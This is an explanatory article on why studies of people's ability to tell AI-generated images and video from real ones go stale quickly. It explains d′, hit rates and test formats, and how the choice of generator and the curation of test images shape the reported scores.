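# Why studies of whether people can tell AI-generated content from human content go out of date so quickly

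## What these studies measure and what it means for one to go stale

Computer programs can now produce photographs, articles, poems, voices and conversation that many people mistake for the work of other people, and researchers have run many experiments to find out how well people can tell the difference. Participants usually look at or listen to a mixture of AI-generated items and real or human-made ones and say which is which, and the researchers count the correct answers. Such an experiment is called a discrimination study, and its participants are called judges. The generator is the specific version of the AI model or product that made the AI items. Each image, text, recording or conversation is a test item (psychologists say "stimulus").

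Journalists, companies and other researchers often quote the results as facts about people in general. According to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, about 2,200 people rated how real 200 faces looked in a study that appeared in January 2026, and they spotted deepfakes (AI-made media that misrepresent a person) only at chance. Chance is the score expected from guessing, 50% when the two kinds of item are equally common. In October 2026, Guo, Jia and colleagues reported in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* that untrained judges got about 78% of single face images right when the fakes came from GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, but only 57% when they came from StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. All of these figures can be correct, but each applies to particular generators, items, instructions and people at one moment, and it can mislead when someone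 quotes it without those details.

### One item at a time, or a pair

Most discrimination studies use one of two formats. In the single-item format, the judge sees one item and answers "AI" or "real". In the pair format, the judge sees an AI item and a real item together and picks out the AI one. Guo and colleagues gave every judge ten questions of each kind before any training, though in the pairs they asked for the real face, which is an equivalent task. The single-item format resembles seeing a stranger's profile photo with nothing to compare it with, while the pair format resembles a quiz or a website that shows a verified photo beside a suspicious one.

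A judge's habits affect the score differently in the two formats. Someone who suspects everything will answer "AI" to most single items, catching many fakes but also mislabeling many real photographs. That suspicion has no effect with a pair, because exactly one of the two items is fake. In *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of teaching notes for psychologists, Georgeson warns that researchers often confuse the two designs, explaining that an experiment is still single-item if it forces people to choose between two answers about one item.

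### Hits, false alarms and d′

When people judge items one at a time, the hit rate is the share of AI items they call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items they call AI. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who answers "AI" every time has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for working psychologists, offers a way to combine them. Suppose every item gives the judge some impression of artificiality, stronger for some items than others. AI items give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The judge has a threshold and says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds it. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Where the judge sets it is the response bias, a general leaning towards one answer whatever the item. How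 far apart the two averages lie is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the formula for it is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The z of the hit rate gives the distance between the judge's threshold and the average AI item, and the z of the false alarm rate gives the distance between the threshold and the average real item. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the two averages. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart.

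Take two invented groups of judges who see equal numbers of AI and real items.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 54% |
| False alarm rate | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 67% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| z(false alarm rate) | 0.00 | −0.84 |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.94 |

Group B is better at telling real items from fakes, even though Group A catches more fakes and would rank higher in a headline about the share of fakes detected. Group A also wrongly labels half of the real items as fake. If it were as cautious as Group B, which mislabels only 20% of real items, its hit rate would drop to about 38%, below Group B's.

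Accuracy ranks these two groups correctly, but not every pair. Georgeson gives a hypothetical example in which doctors find 80% of tumours with 20% false alarms, and a machine finds 98% with 38% false alarms. Both are right 80% of the time, but the doctors' d′ is 1.68 and the machine's is 2.36. Accuracy understates sensitivity when there is a strong leaning towards one answer.

The measure is free of response bias only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot tell from "yes or no" answers whether they do. Ratings on a scale do show this, which is one reason to ask for them. A hit or false alarm rate of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite z, so researchers have to adjust the counts slightly. Such rates are common when each judge sees only a handful of items.

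### How a hit rate becomes a fact about people

Researchers still sometimes confuse the hit rate with accuracy. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed people silent five-second clips of one person speaking, some real and some from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Viewers caught 52.6% of the AI clips, which the researchers describe as near chance. But a hit rate has no fixed chance level, because a guesser's hit rate depends on how often they say "AI". Viewers also recognised 76.0% of the real clips. If they called the remaining 24.0% fake, their accuracy across both kinds was about 64% and their d′ about 0.77, clearly better than guessing. The researchers' comparison with two other recent sets is sounder. Viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in those sets and recognised real videos about equally well in all three, so the lower hit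 rate on the new clips points to lower sensitivity.

An older figure, 24.5%, has been repeated much more widely. It comes from *Deepfake detection* (Korshunov and Marcel, 2020), which took 60 face-swap videos from a Facebook collection, sorted them by eye into five groups of twelve according to how visible the faults were, and mixed them with the 60 originals. The viewers, staff and students at a Swiss research institute, identified 24.5% of the most convincing group as fake, compared with 71.1% of the "easy" group, and correctly identified 82.2% of the originals. Over all 120 videos, their answers gave an area under the ROC curve of 87.47%, which can be read as the chance that a randomly drawn fake looks more suspicious than a randomly drawn original. The viewers therefore did well overall, and the 24.5% describes only their results on twelve videos chosen for being hard.

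Later sources cite the 24.5% figure without most of that context. A review, *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023), gives it as people's "accuracy" on difficult videos and concludes that people cannot identify good deepfakes. A statistics page headed *Deepfakes*, from the entertainment-industry registry EIDR, reports that human subjects identified high-quality deepfake videos "only 24.5% of the time", without giving the year or the generator. Korshunov and Marcel measured what they set out to measure, but they are partly responsible for how the figure is used, because they concluded that good deepfakes confuse people in 75.5% of cases.

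### The same ability, two scores

The test format also changes the score, even when ability stays the same. A judge without response bias who sees single items will be right Φ(d′/2) of the time, where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. A judge who sees pairs compares two impressions. The difference between them averages d′, with a standard deviation of √2, and the judge is right whenever that difference points the correct way, which happens Φ(d′/√2) of the time. For Group A's d′ of 0.52, this gives about 60% on single items and 64% on pairs. For Group B's 0.94, it gives 68% and 75%. Someone comparing a 64% from a pair study with a 60% from a single-item study might therefore report a difference between two populations that have the same ability.

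Data from Guo and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula, using group averages and ignoring response bias. Their judges scored 57% on single StyleGAN2 faces, from which the formula predicts 60% on pairs, and they scored 62%. For GPT-5 faces, they scored 78% on single images and 85% on pairs, close to the predicted 87%. The formula was less accurate for StyleGAN3 faces, where the judges scored 65% on single images and 67% on pairs instead of the predicted 71%, and the gain was not statistically significant. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the predicted advantage of pairs holds for detecting faint signals but sometimes fails when people must tell two kinds of thing apart. The formula is accurate enough to show that raw percentages from the two formats are not directly comparable, but not to convert between them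 exactly.

### Invalid and out of date

A quoted result can mislead because the study was never valid, or because it was valid and has aged.

A study can be wrong from the day it appears, rather than going out of date, because its test items or its analysis are flawed. If the AI videos carry a watermark, or run shorter than the real ones, judges can tell them apart without looking at the faces. Shykula and colleagues tried to prevent this by cutting every clip to five seconds at one resolution, rejecting any source video in which software found text in any of ten sampled frames, checking the commercial clips for watermarks and removing the sound. Georgeson describes a flawed analysis in a 1998 experiment on seeing motion, which treated a hit rate as if it were accuracy. The paper reported that a moving image shown beforehand made people worse or better at detecting motion, depending on the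 image's direction, when it had most likely changed only how inclined they were to give one answer.

An aged study differs from a faulty one because its numbers were right for the items and judges it had. Replication can help to tell the two apart. The political scientist Kevin Munger observes in *Against Replication* that most social science procedures never happen twice in the same way, since a job-training course has a new teacher and a new class each time. He makes an exception for research with digital media, where a later researcher can show people exactly the same thing. Someone who doubts an old discrimination study can therefore show the original images to similar judges. If they score differently, either the original study was faulty or people have changed. If they score the same, the original study was sound, but it may still be useless as a guide to current generators.

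### Temporal validity and the case against pessimism

Studies that go stale lack what *Knowledge Decays* (Munger 2019) calls temporal validity. This is a form of external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it, applied to the future. Methods for carrying a result from one place to another assume that every condition that matters in the new place already occurred somewhere in the data. This assumption fails over time, because the future contains conditions that no earlier study could have included. Munger's example is censorship, which governments could use to secure favourable media until enough people had phones with cameras and internet access. No study from before the mid-2000s could have allowed for smartphones. Knowledge decays at different speeds in different fields, and Munger thinks it decays fastest in research on online behaviour. Even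 very well-funded work goes out of date. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* gives the example of a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram from 2020 that were published in 2023. Instagram had rebuilt its feed in between, and Munger calls one of the experiments "already historical".

Munger (2023) presented the problem as a contradiction: applying a finding elsewhere requires knowledge of the place where it will be applied, predictions apply to the future, and nobody has knowledge of the future. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) replied in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* that this conclusion "may be overly pessimistic". They argue that every causal inference rests on assumptions, including those from randomised experiments, so needing an assumption about the future is no special defect. They also argue that a finding can remain useful after its numerical estimate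 stops applying in new settings. The germ theory of disease, for example, amounts to advice to look for a microorganism, which often fails but is still worth having. They add that much social change is adaptation by people with visible motives, and that researchers can study this adaptation in its own right. For example, AI companies tune their models to do well on a test once it becomes famous.

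Munger's premise is plainly true of discrimination studies, because each new generator is a condition that no earlier study included. The point about motives is also persuasive, since developers want to remove visible faults and the public learns what to look for. But newer generators are not always harder to detect. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with faces, the newest generators were among the easiest. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the overall polish that GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a 2024 image generator) give portraits, which untrained people notice. StyleGAN2's mistakes are harder to spot because they appear in earrings and the edges of hair. This explanation may well hold after the percentages are out of date, as Jang and colleagues would hope. New tests are still needed, though, and Guo and colleagues say that any forecast of difficulty based on visible faults must be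 checked with real judges.

### What a score depends on

Four things determine the score in a discrimination study, and each can change after publication. One is the generator, which accounts for the gap of about twenty points between scores for StyleGAN2 and GPT-5 faces in the same experiment.

The choice of items also affects the result. The gap between 24.5% and 71.1% in Korshunov and Marcel's study comes from sorting videos from a single collection. Researchers who show only the most convincing outputs, a practice called curation, measure a generator at its best, while those who use unselected outputs measure something closer to its everyday quality. The choice of real items matters just as much, because people can easily mistake a heavily retouched photograph for a generated one.

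Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompt, examples, settings and any further training the researchers used with the generator. Shykula and colleagues ran the same open-source video models once from a written description and once from the first frame of a real video, which supplies a real face in a real room. Guo and colleagues typed descriptions of portraits into ChatGPT. Asking for a badly lit phone snapshot might have removed some of the polish that helped people identify the GPT-5 faces as AI-generated, so the 78% result reflects the prompts as well as the model.

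Finally, results depend on the judges' age and training. In Guo and colleagues' study, people aged 18 to 24 did better than older people before training. A video of one to three minutes about StyleGAN3's typical faults, with five practice questions, raised scores on StyleGAN3 pairs from 66.5% to 89.2%. Across the study, the gains had not significantly faded five months later among participants who came back. But after a general lesson covering all five generators, scores on single Stable Diffusion 3.5 images fell from 88.0% to 81.2%, because judges had begun to call more of the real photographs fake.

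## Photographs: the same test on older and newer image generators

Image generators change faster than anything else that determines a score. In late 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a comparison of older and newer ones. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial image generator that opened to the public in 2022, about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. Both figures describe the same population, which removes one common obstacle to comparing old and new results. The meaning of the 17-point drop depends on what the percentages count.

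### Reading 71% and 54%

"Identified AI-generated images 54% of the time" would usually mean a hit rate, but Das also describes 54% as "close to chance", which makes sense only if the figure is accuracy.

If the figures are accuracies from equal numbers of AI and real images, people are close to guessing on the newer models. For judges without response bias, d′ is twice the z-score of the accuracy, so it fell from about 1.1 to about 0.2. Accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of real photographs that judges recognise. If judges saw the same real photographs alongside both groups of AI images, that share is the same for both groups, so the hit rate must have fallen by 34 points for accuracy to fall by 17.

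If they are hit rates, their meaning depends on the false alarm rate, and the table shows what they would imply at three invented values of it.

| False alarm rate | Accuracy, early Midjourney | Accuracy, models since 2025 | d′, early Midjourney | d′, models since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 65.5% | 57.0% | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 60.5% | 52.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

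The gap in d′ is about 0.45 in every row because the false alarm rate cancels when one d′ is subtracted from the other. So even someone who doesn't know the false alarm rate can conclude that the newer images were harder, provided that the same people judged both sets of images in one mixture with the same real photographs. If different people judged them, or the same people judged them at different times, the false alarm rates may differ and not cancel. For example, a suspicious group of people that catches 71% of fakes and mislabels 47% of real photographs has the same d′, about 0.63, as a cautious group that catches 54% and mislabels 30%.

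On either reading, the newer models as a group are probably harder to spot. Only the first reading supports "close to chance". We can't tell from either whether the newer models resemble one another, and there is good reason to think they don't.

### Two models from one company

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, tested five generators in one experiment. In April 2025, 104 German-speaking adults each judged 50 images online without knowing how many were fake. Half were real photographs from the free stock sites Unsplash and Pixabay. The other 25 were generated, five each by five of the top-ranked models in GenAI Arena, a public comparison of openly available generators. All of them showed landscapes, buildings or interiors, because most earlier work had focused on faces and bodies. The researchers used short prompts that named a subject and a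 photographic style, and sometimes added an invented camera filename to make the result look more like a photograph. They then chose which images to use.

Participants classified 31.83 of the 50 images correctly on average, an accuracy of 63.7%. The abstract mistakenly describes this figure as the share of AI images they identified. They caught about 17 of the 25 AI images (a hit rate of 68%) and correctly judged 14.78 of the 25 photographs to be real (59%), so their false alarm rate was 41%.

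The results for single generators were much further apart. People caught 87% of the images from Kolors, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. They called real photographs AI 41% of the time, more often than they did the FLUX.1-dev images. As a result, d′ is negative for FLUX.1-dev, at about −0.3, while for Kolors it is about 1.3. Judges' average confidence on the FLUX.1-dev images was 65 out of 100, only slightly lower than for the other models, and they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Those who did suspect the pictures often complained that they were too tidy. One wrote that "the lanes look too clean".

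Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1-dev and a faster version, FLUX.1-schnell, together in August 2024. The odds of identifying an image as AI-generated (the probability of catching it divided by the probability of missing it) were about seven times higher for the faster version, so release date alone does not determine how easy a model's images are to detect.

The size of that gap is uncertain because each model contributed only five pictures. Högemann and colleagues put the ratio of the odds somewhere between about 2 and 33. People who looked at the same picture tended to give the same answer, so each extra judgment of a picture added little. About a quarter of the variation in correctness (0.243) was associated with the image and less than 1% with the person. The standard correction for 104 judgments per image divides the number of answers by 1 + (104 − 1) × 0.243, or about 26. The full correction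 also allows for the slight similarity among one person's answers, and it reduces the 5,200 answers to the equivalent of 197 independent ones. Using fifty more images from each model would have narrowed the range far more than recruiting another thousand people, which would have made little difference.

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, images from FLUX.1-dev were still reliably harder to detect than those from Kolors, Playground v2 and FLUX.1-schnell, but not those from Playground v2.5. They found no reliable differences among the four easier models.

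### An average that describes no generator

The hit rate of 68% in this experiment doesn't describe FLUX.1-dev, at 29%, or Kolors, at 87%. An average hit rate over several generators is

average hit rate = (share of AI images from generator 1 × its hit rate) + (share from generator 2 × its hit rate) + …

and the researchers choose the shares. Högemann and colleagues gave every generator a fifth of the AI images. *Human vs. AI* (2024), a study with 200 participants, split its AI images equally between two generators. Equal shares are fair to the generators, but there is no reason to expect the images that people meet online to come in equal shares.

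The next table uses each generator's hit rate from the Högemann experiment and changes only the mix of generators. The four models other than FLUX.1-dev had an average hit rate of 78%. The accuracy column assumes that judges see equal numbers of real photographs and AI images and still recognise 59% of the real ones.

| Source of the AI images | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five models equally (the actual experiment) | 68% | 64% |
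| The four models other than FLUX.1-dev | 78% | 69% |
| Half FLUX.1-dev, half the other four | 54% | 56% |
| FLUX.1-dev only | 29% | 44% |
| Kolors only | 87% | 73% |

If one team had published the second row in 2024 and another the third row in 2025, journalists would have reported that people's ability to spot AI images had fallen from 78% to 54% in a year, without any improvement in the generators or decline in the judges. The real effect of changing the mixture could be larger or smaller than the table shows, since people who see few obvious fakes may become less suspicious of every image.

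The third row also happens to match the 54% that Das reports for models since 2025. If that figure is a hit rate, people might catch pictures from every model about half the time, or they might easily catch pictures from some models and almost none from others. The difference matters because a deliberate forger can choose the generator, so the risk from forgers depends on the lowest hit rate in the group. Someone estimating how many AI pictures go unnoticed on social media needs an average weighted by how much people use each generator.

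Differences between generators probably also explain some of the disagreement in this field. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper about synthetic legal evidence, reports "mixed results" from studies of whether people can spot AI images. Studies that used different mixtures of generators would give mixed results even if their participants were equally able.

### A very large average

The average based on the most judgments comes from Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that 62% of about 287,000 judgments were correct. More than 12,500 people around the world took part. Each round showed 15 images drawn at random from stock photo libraries and various AI models, according to TechSpot. Participants made about 23 judgments each on average, so some must have played more than once.

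With so many judgments, random error in the 62% is tiny. But the figure is an average over the generators in the quiz, and a different set could have produced 55% or 70% with equal precision.

Roca and colleagues found that people did best on human portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Particle.news' *Humans Identify AI Images With Just 62% Accuracy, Study Shows* gives 65% for AI portraits and 59% for natural scenes. The order varies between studies, however. Högemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cooke and colleagues in which people did worse on faces (46.6%) than on landscapes (54.4%), and a smaller 2023 study in which they did better on people than on landscapes. This is probably because the face pictures came from different generators. Some systems specialise in faces and make very good ones, while a general-purpose system may be better at mountains than at eyes and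 hands.

The oldest kind of image generator in the quiz fooled people most often. People failed to spot images from generative adversarial networks (GANs) 55% of the time, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one making images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. Researchers introduced GANs in 2014, but most image generators now use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears.

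People were wrong about 55% of the GAN images, so they correctly called 45% of them AI. They were right about 63% of all the AI images and 62% of all the images. If the quiz showed equal numbers of real and AI images, they recognised about 61% of the real photographs and called the other 39% AI. They were therefore only slightly more likely to call a GAN image AI than to call a real photograph AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.15.

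The Microsoft researchers argue that the look of a generator's pictures depends on its training data, and they warn against crediting the architecture. This is plausible, and it would help explain why release dates are such a poor guide to how easily people recognise the pictures as AI. A system trained on ordinary snapshots will tend to make ordinary-looking pictures, and one trained on glossy advertising will tend to make glossy ones, whichever was released first. If its customers want beautiful images, a company that improves its model to suit them can make the results easier to recognise as AI.

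### Does detection get steadily harder?

Surveys by the company Conjointly also point to a decline over time, which fits the Epoch AI figures. Conjointly asked consumers to tell AI images from real ones in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. The second round had 310 respondents (Lee, 2024, *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*). The third had 301 US adults, who each judged six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (Conjointly, *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*). The company's marketing manager announced that people's ability "has declined to chance levels" (Davenport, 2025). But the last round used only six AI images, all from one model, and the Högemann experiment shows how much results can depend on a handful of pictures. The decline may be due to Gemini 2.5 Flash, or to those six images, as much as to the passing of two years.

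Two other studies don't fit a smooth decline from 71% to 54%. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), which used generators that existed by the spring of 2023, people mistook AI images for real ones 44.2% of the time, a hit rate of about 56%. They recognised 66.9% of real photographs, so their accuracy was about 61%. Pocol and colleagues found almost the same accuracy in a 2024 experiment summarised by Högemann and colleagues. Their 260 participants caught 52.6% of images from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, both from 2022, and recognised 68.5% of real ones. If the Epoch AI figures are hit rates, images from these early generators were already as hard to catch as those from models since 2025. If they are accuracies, the early generators' images were harder to catch than early Midjourney's but easier than the recent models'. The judges and pictures differed too much between studies for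 a close comparison.

Some newer models produce images that people find easier to identify as AI-generated, such as the GPT-5 faces in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Kolors may be another example. It came out in July 2024, after both Playground models, and had the highest hit rate of the five, but its lead over the other easy models was too small to be reliable with so few images.

New generators are not always harder to spot than older ones. The claim that the hardest generator available keeps getting harder to spot is much more defensible, because old generators usually remain usable after new ones appear, and a forger can keep whichever works best. A new release can therefore lower the lowest hit rate or leave it unchanged, but only better-prepared judges can raise it. For faces, the lowest hit rate was already close to chance by the time of StyleGAN2 in 2020, so it has had little room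 to fall since. It had further to fall for landscapes and interiors, but judging by FLUX.1-dev, at least one model had probably come close to chance on those by 2024.

Even identical percentages may not be comparable. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also reports an accuracy of 54%, but for 120 deliberately difficult cases in which the AI pictures were carefully selected Midjourney images. The 71% for early Midjourney is close to the result of a survey by Joe Youngblood, in which 4,016 US consumers chose correctly 71.63% of the time among images from tools including Midjourney, DALL-E and the 2025 model Grok 3. But that survey showed AI and real pictures side by side, according to DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren’t Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows*, and the formula for pairs converts its result to about 66% on single images. Scores for individual images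 ranged from 18% to over 83%, even though the researchers had picked the most realistic of five attempts each time. Kamali, Groh and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with more than 50,000 participants that detection also depends on which pictures people see and how long they can look at them.

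## Photographs: how the choice of test images changes the score

The same prompt can produce a convincing picture one time and an obvious fake the next, so researchers affect the score when they choose which images to keep. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* by comparing images they had picked with unpicked images from the same prompts. They also tested how the scene, visible flaws and viewing time affect the score.

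### How the researchers built the test

The researchers collected 149 real photographs of people from the internet and confirmed details such as the photographer, publisher and date. They then wrote prompts for similar scenes and made more than 3,000 images with Midjourney (versions 5 and 6), Adobe Firefly (Image 2) and Stable Diffusion, an open model that users can modify. They lengthened the prompts until the results looked realistic. For Stable Diffusion, they also added steps that redrew faces and hands or imitated phone snapshots. They kept 450 images that did not look fake at first glance, of which 207 came from Midjourney, 133 from Firefly and 110 from Stable Diffusion.

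Anyone could visit the test website, judge one image at a time and learn the correct answer after each. The paper's headline totals, 50,444 participants and 749,828 answers, cover all 1,083 images that the site showed in 2024. In the main phase, which used the 450 AI images and 149 photographs, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers.

These participants recognised 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. But the researchers wanted to study ambiguous images, so they left out any that people identified correctly more than 90% of the time. This removed 68 AI images and only 4 photographs. If all 68 belonged to the 450 and had an average hit rate of 95%, putting them back would raise the overall hit rate to about 79%.

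### What picking the best images does

For the comparison, Kamali and colleagues sampled 39 of the 450 images, spread across the range of difficulty. They reran the prompt for each at least 11 times and kept every result, which gave them 482 unselected images. New visitors judged these alongside the same 149 photographs.

The picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected ones. For one prompt, people caught the picked Stable Diffusion image 37% of the time. They caught twelve new images from the same prompt between 42% and 83% of the time, with a median of 59%. Across the 39 prompts, the benefit of picking was much larger for the images that had fooled the most people.

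| Hit rate of the picked image | How much higher the hit rate was for unselected images |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| Over 80% | 4 points |

The top row overstates how much a person can gain by choosing images carefully. The researchers picked the images by eye but sorted them into these rows by score. If only 35% of people catch an image, that is partly luck, and new images generated from the same prompt will usually be easier to spot. The 31 points are closer to what someone could gain by testing pictures on an audience first. Choosing by eye is less reliable. The picked image was harder to spot than the average new one for 35 of the 39 prompts, but harder than all the new ones for only 18.

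Picking images also helped some generators more than others. It lowered detection accuracy by 7.8 points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. Among the picked portraits, Firefly's were slightly harder to spot than Midjourney's (73% against 76%), but they might well be easier to spot in a study that used every output.

The prompt also affects the score. The hit rate for the picked image correlated at 0.53 with the average for new images from the same prompt. A request for a portrait of a blond American faculty member kept producing convincing pictures, while a request for a family photo of a Persian astronaut with a husband and two toddlers kept producing obvious fakes.

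### Scene, flaws and viewing time

The paper's summary is that people detect AI images more easily as scenes become more complex. The averages support this only in part. (The d′ values here come from the two percentages in each row.)

| Scene | AI images recognised | Real photographs recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.16 |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.44 |
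| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.44 |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.29 |

Portraits were the hardest, but candid groups, which the researchers classed as the most complex scenes, came next. Leaving out the easiest images may have hidden part of the effect of scene type, because the researchers found it difficult to make non-portraits without noticeable faults. Three quarters of the Stable Diffusion images were portraits, compared with 30% of those from the other two tools, so part of the effect comes from the generators. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found a larger difference between scene types. People caught 58.3% of AI images of everyday life but only 39.6% of those showing what the researchers called special scenarios, and they recognised about 80% of the real photographs in both groups.

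Kamali and colleagues sort visible flaws into five classes:

- Anatomical flaws, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck.
- Stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin or a cinematic look.
- Functional flaws, such as a guitar with slack strings, a backpack strap that melts into a jacket, or garbled lettering.
- Violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions.
- Sociocultural flaws, meaning scenes that social custom makes unlikely, such as swimwear at a funeral.

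The researchers labelled the flaws in the 218 AI images that people had correctly identified less than 80% of the time. Average hit rates were almost the same for images with functional flaws (64.1%), stylistic flaws (64.9%) and anatomical flaws (65.0%). Too few images had physical or sociocultural flaws for a comparison. However, 32.8% of the images with functional flaws had hit rates between 40% and 60%, compared with 21.4% for anatomical flaws and 22.4% for stylistic ones. Of the comments visitors left to explain their suspicions, 61% mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional problems, although functional flaws were the most common in the labelled images. People seem to look for anatomical flaws first. Because the 80% limit removed the images with glaring flaws, the similar averages don't show that anatomical flaws, such as an extra finger, are generally as hard to notice as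 functional ones, such as a slack guitar string.

Most of these classes still appeared in 2026. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) went through about 13,000 pictures, mainly from Google's Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein, to build *SalArt-VQA*, a test of whether AI models can find such faults. In June 2026 they reported wrong numbers of fingers, merged and malformed parts, impossible reflections and shadows, and unreadable text, covering the anatomical, functional and physical classes. They kept 356 flawed images, 30 of them from an older collection. This count can't be used to work out a failure rate, because they favoured scenes that often go wrong and kept only simple compositions with one clear fault. They did not look for breaches of social custom or purely stylistic flaws, but the polish that gave away GPT-5 portraits in Guo and colleagues' October 2026 experiment suggests that stylistic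 flaws persist too.

Viewing time gives the cleanest result in the Kamali experiment because the researchers assigned it at random. After five images, each picture stayed on screen for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or for as long as the visitor wanted. At 1 second, people were right about 72% of AI images and 72% of photographs, and at 5 seconds about 77% of each. Accuracy on photographs then levelled off, while accuracy on AI images rose to 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20. More time may reveal a flaw in an AI image, such as a slack string, but it rarely reveals anything that proves a photograph is real. Unlimited time helped most with images that had functional flaws, raising accuracy 18 points above the one-second figure, compared with 11 for the anatomical and stylistic classes. In one extreme case, accuracy on an AI image rose from 27% at 1 second to 70% at 20.

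### A test meant to resemble a news feed

In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues tried to measure how well people spot AI content while scrolling online. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2025. Its 1,276 participants, all living in North America, were right 49.4% of the time on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. The last figure may not be comparable with the others, because people chose among four answers for those clips (real, fake picture, fake sound or both fake). If only an exact match counted as correct, a guesser would score 25%.

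The image test used 48 AI pictures and 48 real ones. Half of all the pictures showed faces, and the rest showed animals, landscapes or food. Cooke and colleagues took the AI faces from public collections made with GANs, the older type of generator. They matched these by race, sex and age with real faces from FFHQ, a collection of photographs from the photo site Flickr. The other AI pictures came from GANs and early diffusion models. All the generators predated 2024. People scrolled through the items at their usual browsing speed, with no feedback and no hint of how many were fake.

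The researchers used only tools open to the public, and they argue that this made the items typical of the AI content people were posting. A sample of actual posts would have been stronger evidence. Their results support a claim about what anyone could make with public tools before 2024 and what people would miss without captions, comments or a chance to check the source. They do not show how often people miss the AI images in their own feeds, which depends on what others post. By 2024 many of those images came from Midjourney and similar diffusion tools, not from GAN face collections. The researchers also used AI items from existing online content only after confirming that they had visible faults, which probably made the test a little easier.

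The pictures in the Cooke study came from older generators and had not been selected for being convincing, yet people did far worse on them than on the images Kamali and colleagues chose. Quick browsing can't explain much of this gap, since Kamali's participants were right 72% of the time after seeing an image for one second. GAN faces are a likelier cause, because people were already close to chance on them in 2020. The participants also differed. Kamali's were volunteers on a fake-spotting website who got feedback, and they began by calling 63% of images fake. Cooke's were paid and had to imagine a news feed. Across all media, they recognised 64.6% of real items but only 38.8% of those with AI content, which amounts to a strong bias towards answering "real" and a d′ of only about 0.09.

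### A careful deceiver and an ordinary feed

Hand-picked images show what a careful deceiver can achieve, while unselected output is closer to what people usually see. If one team had tested the hand-picked Stable Diffusion image from the Kamali experiment and another had tested a typical image from the same prompt, they would have reported hit rates of 37% and 59%. Both figures would be correct, but the difference would not be evidence that generators had improved or that people had become worse at spotting fakes.

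Pavão ran each Midjourney v7 prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, arguing that people who share AI portraits usually post their best attempt. Participants recognised 51.8% of the AI images and 55.8% of the real ones, a d′ of about 0.19. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, used a fixed procedure instead of selecting the most realistic images. They gave each of 70 real portraits to ChatGPT-4o and to Imagen 3, had each system write a prompt to recreate it, and used the picture that system made from its own prompt. Their 1,664 participants were right 85.2% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, reports a hit rate of 84.7%.

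Hit rates in the two experiments differ by about 33 points, and how the images were picked probably does not explain the whole gap. In the Kamali experiment, picking made a difference of 31 points for the images that fooled the most people, and usually much less. The experiments also used different generators and different real photographs.

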